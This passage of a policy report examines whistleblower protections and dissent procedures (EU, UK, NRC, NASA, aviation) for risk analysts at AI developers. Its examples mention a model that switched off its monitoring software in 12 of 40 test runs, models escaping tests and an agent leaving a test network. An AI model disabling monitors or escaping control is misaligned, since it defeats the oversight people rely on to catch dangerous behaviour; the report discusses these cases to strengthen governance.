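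A company with good records could answer most such claims by showing that it had decided on the dismissal before the report. This would be harder if managers had criticised the analyst's performance only in conversation. The bill does little to deter false complaints. Under the airline procedure it borrows, the Labor Department can order someone who brings a frivolous or bad-faith complaint to pay the employer's legal fees, but only up to $1,000.

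## What does European and British law protect?

An employee in Paris, like one in San Francisco, usually has to report a breach of law to get protection. But European law requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring an alarming test result can be a breach. The United Kingdom has no comparable law for AI developers, but its whistleblower act protects people who report a danger to health or safety, even if no one has broken a rule.

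### The Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) sets minimum standards that member states must write into their own laws, so an employee brings her claim under national law, such as French or Irish law. The directive covers far more people than California's SB 53, including self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, trainees, former staff and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report.

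The directive could also protect outside evaluators. It covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, as well as the organisations that employ them, and it counts cancelling a contract early as retaliation. If a tester at an outside firm reported that a developer had hidden bad results, the developer couldn't lawfully punish her by ending the firm's contract. The federal bill before the US Congress has no equivalent protection.

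A breach is an act or omission that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of the rules. A developer that ran every required test but told its testers not to write down the failures might be in breach for defeating the rules' purpose. The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the directive covers it. She can also report a breach that hasn't happened yet if it is very likely.

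The procedure works as follows:

1. Every company with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel. It must keep the reporter's identity confidential, acknowledge her report within seven days, give the case to an impartial person or department, and tell her within three months of the acknowledgement what it is doing and why.

2. She can go straight to an official authority instead. Member states should encourage people to report internally first where that would work and is safe, but the choice is hers. The authority also has seven days to acknowledge the report and three months to respond, or six in justified cases.

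3. She can go public if she has reported to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action within those periods. She can do so sooner if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that going to the authority would expose her to retaliation or achieve little.

The ordinary deadlines are too slow for an analyst who learns of a launch three weeks ahead, so she would have to rely on one of the exceptions. The directive gives a risk of irreversible damage as an example of an imminent danger, and that example would best fit a plan to publish a model's weights. But a court would decide afterwards whether her grounds were reasonable, and if it found they were not, she would lose her protection.

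Each EU member state decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports. Someone who reports anonymously and is later identified still has protection.

The directive helps a dissenter most by shifting the burden of proof. Once she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had justified grounds. Even under the American contributing-factor test, she would first have to prove that the report played a part. In a case under the directive, OpenAI would have to describe and prove the breach of trust for which it says it dismissed the three safety researchers. But the three would first need to have made a report that the directive covers, and conversations with an evaluator such as METR don't obviously count.

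The directive also covers trade secrets. A worker who reasonably believes she has to reveal confidential information to expose a breach doesn't violate her confidentiality agreement by doing so, and no contract or arbitration clause can take that right away. But the directive leaves legal privilege intact, so a developer that involved its lawyers in every safety study, as former researchers say Meta did, could still argue that a worker had no right to reveal those studies.

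### How Article 87 brings in AI

The directive applies only to breaches in listed areas of European law, such as product safety and data protection. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends the directive to infringements of that Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces the text.

Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union adopted amendments that postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendments kept 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, so they didn't delay Article 87. But companies can't yet infringe the postponed duties, so their staff have less to report.

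Frontier developers' staff lose little from this, because the duties on providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks from the most advanced capabilities. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

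If executives shelved a test showing that a model could help attack hospitals, an employee could therefore reasonably suspect an infringement of the duty to assess and mitigate risks. She wouldn't have to find a specific promise in the company's safety framework, as she might in California. But national law may still not protect her. The Future of Life Institute warns in a guide to reporting under the Act that some member states don't meet all the directive's requirements and may be slow to extend their laws to AI.

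### What remains uncovered

The directive does not cover reports of a danger that breaches no rule. If a company assessed a risk properly, added reasonable safeguards and accepted the remaining risk, an analyst who thought this reckless might have no infringement to report. Member states may go further, and Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act also covers reports of dangers to anyone's health or safety. This is useful because several large AI companies have offices in Dublin.

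Protection is less certain for employees who warn about unreleased models. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, shows that the Act still exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. It also largely excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack, so an employee who had warned a European authority about testing it couldn't have been sure of protection.

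Most employees of frontier developers work outside the EU. The Act binds a Californian company that offers its model in Europe, but a researcher in San Francisco normally can't sue her employer under French employment law. California's general whistleblower statute wouldn't protect her for reporting a breach of the Act either, since it covers only violations of federal, state and local law. AIWI points out that some staff in the United States may qualify for protection through the Securities and Exchange Commission, but they would have to report to it separately.

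### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, launched a reporting tool on 24 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission established Artificial Intelligence Act whistleblower tool*. People with a professional connection to a developer can anonymously submit a report and documents in any EU language. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where they can follow the case and answer questions without revealing their identity. Anyone else can use a separate complaints tool, but must give their name and contact details.

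According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the AI Office aims to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days, decide within 14 whether it has authority over the matter, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI's guide to the tool explains that the office can also assess a concern that turns out to involve no violation. The tool is therefore useful for reporting a danger that is legal, provided that the reporter stays anonymous, because the directive may not protect her if her employer identifies her.

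People who used the tool in its first eight months took a larger risk because Article 87 did not yet apply. The Commission acknowledged that the article would not protect them if they broke a non-disclosure agreement, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, thought that existing rules on reporting unsafe products might cover some of them. In Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, he compares their position with that of people abroad who send tips to American regulators, which accept the tips but can do little to protect the senders. The Commission can still do little to protect an employee in California who uses the tool today.

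The Commission's page on the tool gives no figures for its use, so outsiders can't tell how many reports it has received. The directive requires member states to send the Commission each year any statistics they have on reports to their own authorities, but this duty doesn't extend to the AI Office. California's attorney general, by contrast, must start publishing totals in 2027.

### What the Code of Practice asks

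In July 2025 the Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) deals directly with how a company treats its risk analysts.

The Code asks for a board committee or another independent body to oversee how the company manages systemic risk. Executives in charge of research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, must support and monitor risk management, including the assessments, and must not also run research or product development. Someone else must assure the board that the system works. A company that does all this, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have defined responsibilities properly, but it may choose another arrangement.

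This structure would give an analyst a senior ally whose job doesn't depend on the launch, but the chief executive could still overrule them both. The Code also makes top management oversee whether risk staff have enough people, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's superalignment team, which former staff say never got the computing power it was promised, could have cited such a rule, though staff and management could disagree about what counts as "appropriate" resources.

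On risk culture, signatories promise to take measures so that the people responsible for risk approach it in a reasoned and balanced way. The Code then lists examples of what a healthy culture looks like:

- Staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk, and have enough independence to assess it without bias.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know where to take them.
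- People use the internal channels, and the company acts on their reports.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find.
- It doesn't retaliate against someone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that she has reasonable grounds to believe.

The last item is broader than the directive because it doesn't require a breach of any rule. However, the Code lists these items as examples joined by "and/or", so a company could omit one and still claim a healthy culture. An employee also can't sue for a breach of the Code. She would have to persuade the AI Office to pursue it, or rely on the directive, which the Code doesn't change.

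In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting named whistleblower protection as a gap in European law and recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office, which the Commission opened four months later. They also wanted the channel to give whistleblowers the same rights as national channels, including clarity about when they could go public or disclose trade secrets.

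*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Eight names on the April list were no longer on it in September, none of them a frontier developer.

Signing the Code gives a company a simpler way to demonstrate compliance, but following it isn't conclusive proof. Meta has the same legal duties and must show that it meets them another way. A signature is also weak evidence of how a company treats staff. In the Future of Life Institute's grading, all four signatories scored below Meta on checking whether their whistleblowing systems work.

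### The United Kingdom's act

The United Kingdom left the European Union before the deadline for adopting the directive and relies on its Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998. The act covers employees, agency workers and many contractors, but generally not job applicants or people who are genuinely self-employed. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that disclosing the information is in the public interest. The information must also tend to show one of several things, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, environmental damage, or that somebody's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered".

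That last category does not require illegality or, unlike SB 53, a minimum number of victims. The difficulty is the word "likely", which an appeal tribunal in *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about a breach of a legal obligation, took to mean more probable than not. Suppose a researcher thinks a model has a 2% chance of causing a thousand deaths. Her employer could argue that harm is unlikely. She could reply that the act covers likely danger, and that people exposed to such a risk are already in danger. Her reading seems better, because a missing guard rail endangers workers even if most of them never fall, but it is unclear whether a tribunal would apply it to a frontier model.

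The act makes it easiest to report to the employer. A worker can also go to a "prescribed person", an official body on a government list, if she reasonably believes that the matter is within its remit and that her information is substantially true. In 2025 the list had no entry for AI safety. The closest was the Health and Safety Executive, which handles dangers that work poses to the public but has little experience of testing language models. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them, wasn't on the list. A worker could still tell the institute, but she would have to meet the stricter conditions that apply to newspapers and other unlisted recipients.

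Ministers could add the institute by order, without a new act of Parliament. This would probably be the cheapest improvement available, though the institute would need staff to handle reports and has no power to compel companies to do anything. A 2025 bill from Lord Holmes would go further by creating a dedicated AI authority.

Other proposals would change the law for everyone. Baroness Kramer and other parliamentarians have repeatedly introduced bills to create an Office of the Whistleblower, which would set standards and protect people who report. The charity Protect wants the law to require employers to investigate concerns and to cover more kinds of worker. The government has so far made narrower changes. Under the Employment Rights Act 2025, for example, a report of sexual harassment now expressly counts as a protected disclosure.

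### An ignored test result in London

Suppose a researcher works in London for the British subsidiary of a Californian AI developer. In 12 of 40 test runs in a simulated hospital network, a new model switched off the software monitoring it. Her manager in San Francisco leaves the result out of the report to executives. The company will release the model in Britain and the European Union in three weeks.

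SB 53 probably doesn't help her, since she works in London. British employment rights do apply, even if her contract specifies Californian law. She should first write to someone above her manager and give the facts: "The model disabled its monitor in 12 of 40 runs, and the report omits this." A general complaint that the launch is reckless might not count, because the act protects disclosures of information.

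Each further recipient brings its own conditions:

| Whom she tells | What she needs for protection | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| A senior manager | A reasonable belief that the result shows a danger or a breach, and that telling them is in the public interest | Correct the report or delay the launch |
| Her own lawyer | To be seeking legal advice | Advise her and write on her behalf |
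| Health and Safety Executive | Also a reasonable belief that the information is substantially true and within its remit | Investigate, with little expertise in AI |
| AI Security Institute | A reasonable belief that the information is substantially true, no motive of personal gain, and a reasonable decision to go there, normally after telling her employer | Assess the result, but not stop the launch |
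| The EU's AI Office | The same as for the institute | Demand documents, impose fines and restrict the model in the Union |
| A newspaper | The same, though a tribunal is less likely to find the choice reasonable | Publish the story |

If the company won't listen, the AI Office is the most useful recipient for the analyst's disclosure. British law counts breaches of foreign law, so her disclosure can qualify if she reasonably believes that leaving out the result infringes the AI Act, even if a tribunal thinks physical harm is unlikely. She could also use the office's anonymous tool, if enough colleagues saw the test that her report wouldn't identify her.

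If the company dismisses her, she can bring a claim even if it was her first day in the job, and there is no cap on the compensation the tribunal can award. But she wins only if the disclosure was the sole or main reason for the dismissal, which is harder to establish than a contributing factor. A claim over a denied promotion would succeed if the disclosure materially influenced the decision. She has seven days after a dismissal to ask the tribunal to order that her pay continue until the hearing.

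A colleague in the Dublin office could report the same omission to the AI Office without telling the company first. If the company then dismissed him, it would have to prove that it had justified grounds.

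## Do protections for dissenters change what organisations do?

Most research on this question concerns fraud, because fraud leads to lawsuits and settlements that researchers can count. The studies consistently find that employees expose wrongdoing that outsiders miss. They are less clear on whether banning retaliation leads more employees to report it, and they don't measure how often executives override warnings.

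### Who exposes fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, searching about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed each one. Employees did so in 17% of cases, auditors in 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission in 7%. Employees come across evidence in their work that outsiders have to look for.

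Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government receive 15–30% of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained after they accounted for how heavily each industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had. Healthcare also had a smaller share of weak lawsuits, so the rewards don't seem to have led to many weak claims. But healthcare could differ from other industries in ways they didn't measure.

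The study found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's ban on retaliation had any effect. This is only weak evidence that the ban didn't work, because Congress passed the Act in July 2002 and the sample ends in 2004. If the sample had 50 frauds from after the Act, and the ban raised the share that employees exposed from 15% to 20%, employees would have exposed only two or three more frauds, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The study also couldn't count frauds that managers never attempted for fear of a whistleblower.

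### A better test of rewards

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) had a stronger design. It used more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits from 1994 to 2012 and three appeals-court rulings that made suing more rewarding in some parts of the United States. It compared the change in the affected districts with the change elsewhere over the same period. This removes the effects of national trends and permanent differences between districts, but it assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel.

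After the rulings, the affected courts received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average allegation, and the share of cases that ended in a settlement rose by 3%. If the extra lawsuits had mostly been meritless, the settlement rate would probably have fallen. The share of whistleblowers who had first reported internally didn't fall, although companies often object that rewards encourage staff to go straight to the government.

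This is the best evidence here that changing the law changes what employees do. But it concerns financial incentives rather than protection from dismissal, and it covers only fraud against the government.

### How common is retaliation?

Dyck and colleagues found that 82% of the employees who had exposed a fraud under their own names said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Dey and colleagues point out that this often-cited figure is based on 17 people. In their own larger sample, whistleblowers reported no retaliation in only 21% of cases. More than a third of cases involved a firing, and about 16% involved harassment.

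Neither figure measures the chance that an employee who raises a concern will suffer for it. Both studies rely on whistleblowers' own accounts, and both leave out complaints that a company quietly resolved. If 1,000 employees complain, 950 get a satisfactory answer, and most of the other 50 are punished and sue, a study of the lawsuits will find retaliation in nearly every case.

Dey and colleagues also compared whistleblowers with coworkers of similar age and position. The whistleblowers' income was up to 8.6% lower in the long term, or about $6,500 a year, while their expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for 21 years. The researchers estimated each person's income from the median in their neighbourhood, which would miss a pay cut that didn't make someone move. An AI researcher also has more to lose. For someone earning $1 million a year, an 8.6% loss would use up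 the same reward in less than two years.

### Internal reports and later lawsuits

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid less for them. In an earlier version of the study, described in their CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a one-standard-deviation increase in a company's use of its internal reporting system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less in settlements.

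Companies that receive more reports face fewer lawsuits, which suggests that trouble is not the main reason they receive more. Many managers nonetheless take a rise in complaints as a sign of trouble. A board that sees no complaints has little reason to feel reassured.

The correlation doesn't show that encouraging reports prevents lawsuits. Honest, competent managers might earn their staff's trust and also avoid breaking the law. If so, a badly run company would gain little by promoting its hotline. Companies that used their reporting systems more were more profitable and, in a subsample, better governed, which fits that explanation. The data also came from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. Every company in the data had a system, so the study compares heavy use with light use and doesn't measure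 the effect of having a hotline at all. A large employer could test the effect of promoting its hotline by doing so in a random half of its offices and comparing the results.

### The nuclear regulator's dissent procedure

An overruled risk analyst usually has a technical disagreement, not a fraud to report. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, has a procedure for such disagreements. An employee who objects to a draft can file a "non-concurrence". Once the agency has taken a position, she can file a differing professional opinion. NRC (2023) sets out the steps in a management directive:

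1. She normally discusses the problem informally, then submits her opinion in writing. A programme manager screens it and may try to broker a quick agreement, but the case continues unless she withdraws it.
2. A panel of experts who were not involved in the disputed issue reviews her opinion and writes a report. She is consulted on who sits on the panel.
3. A senior manager, usually an office director, reads the report, makes a decision and gives her the reasons.
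4. If she is an employee, she can appeal to the agency's top manager or, for some offices, to the commissioners. Contractors can't appeal.
5. The agency keeps the file and sets deadlines for any follow-up work.

Under the procedure, managers can overrule a dissenter only after reading and answering an independent review. According to NRC (2014), staff had filed 28 dissenting opinions since 2004. The agency surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, and seven said the process had improved the final decision. The survey left out anyone who had resigned, and those people may have been the least satisfied.

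Many people who use the procedure believe it harmed their careers, and this is its best-known failure. In a 2013 survey of staff who had filed non-concurrences, 75% said they received poor performance reviews afterwards, and only 32% thought managers had fully considered their views (*Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent*, Government Executive, 2014). An NRC spokesman replied that a senior manager who had recently filed an objection still had his job.

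The agency's own study of reprisals, released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), warns against generalising from these surveys because so few people had used the procedures. In 2010, the inspector general confirmed that several filers' ratings fell right after they objected, but couldn't show that the objections were the reason. The share of employees who thought it was safe to speak up at the NRC rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, but about a third still believed that using the formal procedures harmed a career.

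The procedure has also been slow. The NRC's goal was to rule on a dissenting opinion within 135 business days, about six months, and on an appeal within another 77. In March 2026 it cut the first goal to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff assigned to a case will now work on nothing else, and the agency will use a screening tool to limit the effort spent on issues that matter less for safety. Mike King, the agency's top manager, said many past cases were "not all that safety significant".

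An AI company could use a 21-day procedure before a launch, but not a six-month one. But a dissenter and her managers often disagree about how significant the issue is, so the screening could settle their dispute before the panel sees it. The NRC had piloted the faster process on two non-concurrences and finished both early, which is little evidence of how well it will handle a difficult case.

Counting the opinions wouldn't answer the question either. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review, points out that the number can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, out of thousands of decisions. That could mean they resolve most disagreements informally, or are afraid to use the procedures.

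### NASA's separate line of authority

NASA went further than the NRC and gave some of its engineers power over decisions. Seventeen years after Challenger, it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another seven astronauts. Engineers had asked for images of possible damage to the wing, but managers hadn't obtained them. The accident board recommended an engineering authority funded independently of the shuttle programme.

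At NASA, programme managers now control the schedule and budget, but engineering, safety and medical officers, who report through a different chain, must approve departures from technical requirements. If an officer and a programme manager can't agree, they write down the facts and both positions and take the dispute to the next level of management. It can go as high as NASA's administrator. Where a risk to people remains, those who will bear it, such as the astronauts, must also consent, whereas the public has no such say over an AI model.

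In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both recorded a "no-go" for the next shuttle flight because foam could break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and that a delay would create schedule pressure later. The two officers accepted his decision and didn't appeal. Discovery flew in July and returned safely. One safe flight doesn't prove Griffin right, but he knew about the objections and answered them, unlike the senior officials who approved Challenger's launch.

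The system works only if somebody objects. In July 2013, water collected in the astronaut Luca Parmitano's helmet during a spacewalk. Staff blamed his drink bag and sent him out again a week later, when more than a litre of water leaked into the helmet and could have drowned him. Investigators found that staff had been reluctant to open a formal inquiry after the first leak because of the work involved. Contractors' staff may also hesitate to object because NASA's guidance didn't make clear when the law protected them from reprisal, as GAO, Congress's audit office, found.

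### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 an airliner crashed into a hill near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake weeks earlier, but pilots at other airlines hadn't heard about it. Partly in response, the Federal Aviation Administration set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System depends on keeping reporters' identities from the people who could punish them. Pilots, controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which has no power to discipline them. NASA's analysts read each report, call the reporter if they need more detail, remove identifying details and add the report to a public database. They also alert the FAA to urgent hazards. The FAA waives penalties for an accidental violation that didn't involve a crime or an accident if the person reported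 it within ten days and meets certain other conditions.

People have sent in about two million reports, so they clearly trust the protection. It is harder to say how many accidents these reports have prevented, because airlines also improved their aircraft and training over the same decades. Nor can anyone use voluntary reports to calculate how often a hazard occurs.

The system can pass on a warning but can't make anyone act on it. Pilots had reported close calls with helicopters near Washington's Reagan National Airport for years before an airliner and an army helicopter collided there in January 2025, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found 85 very close encounters between airliners and helicopters there in FAA records covering just over three years. The FAA had this information before the collision but hadn't moved the helicopter route.

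### Proposals for AI companies

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, adapted a common model from banking in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). In his version, researchers and product managers are responsible for the risks they create. Risk specialists advise and challenge them. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board.

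In a case like the missing monitors at OpenAI, the product team would decide how to run the tests, and the risk specialists would object that nobody was watching the agents. The auditors might tell the board that 12 of 30 hacking tests had run without the monitors that company policy required, but they wouldn't judge whether the launch was safe. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett adds that auditors could receive whistleblowers' reports. He also warns that auditors slow work down and that senior managers can capture them. Having all three groups is no guarantee of safety, since many banks had them before the 2008 financial crisis.

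The risk specialists would have more influence if they were led by a risk officer who reported to the board. The European Union's Code of Practice already calls for a senior risk executive who doesn't run research or products. But if the chief executive sets the risk officer's pay and can fire them without the board's approval, the officer's reports may become milder over time.

A safety veto would let the risk officer block a launch. Whether that helps depends on how often the officer's alarms are right. In the earlier example of a test that catches 80% of flaws, blocking every launch after an alarm gained society 31 per model when 10% of models had a serious flaw, but would lose it about 2 per model if only 2% had one. Like any analyst, the officer might also block too many launches to avoid blame. A temporary veto, which lapses after ten days unless the board upholds it, would limit the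 losses from unnecessary blocks and still give the directors time to review the case.

The mildest proposal is a written override, which lets the executive go ahead only after signing a statement of reasons that the board will see. The Food and Drug Administration has a version of this. Harrison notes that a decision-maker there who goes against a recommendation must explain why in a memo. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who led the agency's drug centre, approved a muscular dystrophy drug that her reviewers thought had not been shown to work. One of them appealed, and the commissioner deferred to Woodcock. The procedure didn't stop the approval, but the agency published the arguments, so doctors and patients could read why her staff disagreed.

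### A signed override in practice

Suppose two analysts at an AI company find that its hacking tests run without the monitors it uses elsewhere. They ask an executive to switch the monitors on, which would delay the release by four days. The executive refuses and has to sign an override.

| What the form records | In this case | How a determined executive could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| The finding, in the analysts' words | "If an agent left the test network, we might not notice for a day" | Press them to soften it, or discuss it only by phone |
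| The request and its cost | Existing monitors on all hacking tests; four days | Call it a scheduling question that needs no form |
| The executive's answer | "I accept the finding, but think an escape too unlikely to justify four days" | Write "We take security very seriously" |
| What would reopen the decision | Any sign that an agent has reached the internet | Choose a condition that nobody will check |
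| Who signs, and when | The executive responsible for the release, before testing continues | Have a junior manager sign |
| Who receives it | The risk officer, the board's safety committee and the staff running the tests, that day | Bury it in a 300-page board pack |

The analysts would know that their own words had reached the directors. The directors could ask why four days mattered so much, and an outside evaluator could later compare the answer with what happened. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's directors saw the two employees' e-mails about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack.

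The condition for reopening the decision might have mattered most in that case. If an earlier override had listed signs of an escape as grounds for reopening it, and the staff on duty had known this, the observation in May or the alert in June would have sent the decision back to the executive. This might still have made no difference, because an executive who thinks the risk is small can sign a form in two minutes, and busy directors may not object.

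The company could make evasion harder by letting analysts open the form themselves and send it directly to the committee. Internal auditors could also ask testers in private whether they had raised objections that never reached a form. If executives kept five of a year's 50 objections off the record, an auditor who checked 20 at random would have a 93% chance of finding at least one. But an executive who expects a bad result can still cancel the study before there is anything to override, so the company would also need to record cancelled studies.

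### What the safeguards cost

If a board's safety committee spends 12 hours a year on objections to overrides, it has 72 minutes for each when it receives ten, but less than four when it receives 200. Analysts may well file that many, since anyone who didn't object could be blamed after an accident. The NRC's staff file few objections, which suggests that such a high number isn't inevitable, though fear may be part of the reason they file so few.

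A signed override would also be useful evidence for a reporter or an injured person's lawyer. This gives executives a reason to think carefully, but also a reason not to commission the analysis, as in the earlier example of a court that imposed a heavier penalty for an ignored alarm. Requiring companies to run certain tests would reduce that incentive. Companies could also keep the override forms confidential through their lawyers, but outside evaluators might then be unable to read them.

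Analysts may soften their reports because an executive will have to sign to overrule them. An analyst who would tell a colleague that the monitoring was "hopeless" might write that it "could be strengthened", especially if the executive decides her bonus. Asking her for a number would help, such as the chance that an escape would go unnoticed for an hour. She could still understate it, but the company could later check it against a drill.

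Delay does more harm when a warning is wrong. A company could match the procedure to the request, as the NRC now tries to do. A request to switch on existing monitors might need an answer the same day, while a proposal to cancel a model would justify a panel and several weeks of review. The analyst should be able to appeal if managers put her warning in the wrong category.

### Which findings apply to AI?

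The finding that employees learn of problems before outsiders do should apply strongly to AI, because AI companies are secretive. Customers can't see an unreleased model, and most evaluators see only what a company shows them. The finding that financial rewards encourage people to report problems applies only where the law pays for the information. Such rewards would help expose a developer that lied to the government about its tests, but not one that accepted a terrible risk without lying about it.

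Stubben and Welch's method won't work for frontier developers, because they compared more than 1,000 companies and only a handful train the most capable models. If the two developers with the most hotline reports had the fewest accidents, that could easily be luck. Researchers would do better to study changes within one company, such as how long managers took to answer warnings before and after a new rule.

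The small number of companies also makes it harder to copy aviation's reporting system. A pilot who reports to NASA is hard to identify among thousands of others, but a description of an unusual AI model might immediately identify its developer, and perhaps the team. A similar system could still help, because several developers have had models escape from tests, and each could have learned from the others' near misses. A trusted body could publish the type of failure and the fix without details of the model. It would also need the power, which NASA lacks, to ask each company what it had done in response.

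The NRC's procedure is the closest match to an AI analyst's situation because it covers technical disagreements in which nobody has broken a law. But NRC staff have federal job protections, and the agency has no profits to protect, although fees from the companies it regulates cover most of its budget. An AI company that used the same procedure would probably face more pressure to reject dissent, and its staff would have less job security.

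People in the other fields could also often find out who had been right. A court case can expose a fraud, and engineers can examine a damaged wing. AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and years without one wouldn't settle the argument. But they can test narrower claims. If an analyst says an escaped agent would go unnoticed for a day and an executive says an hour, the company can stage an escape and measure how long it takes someone to notice.
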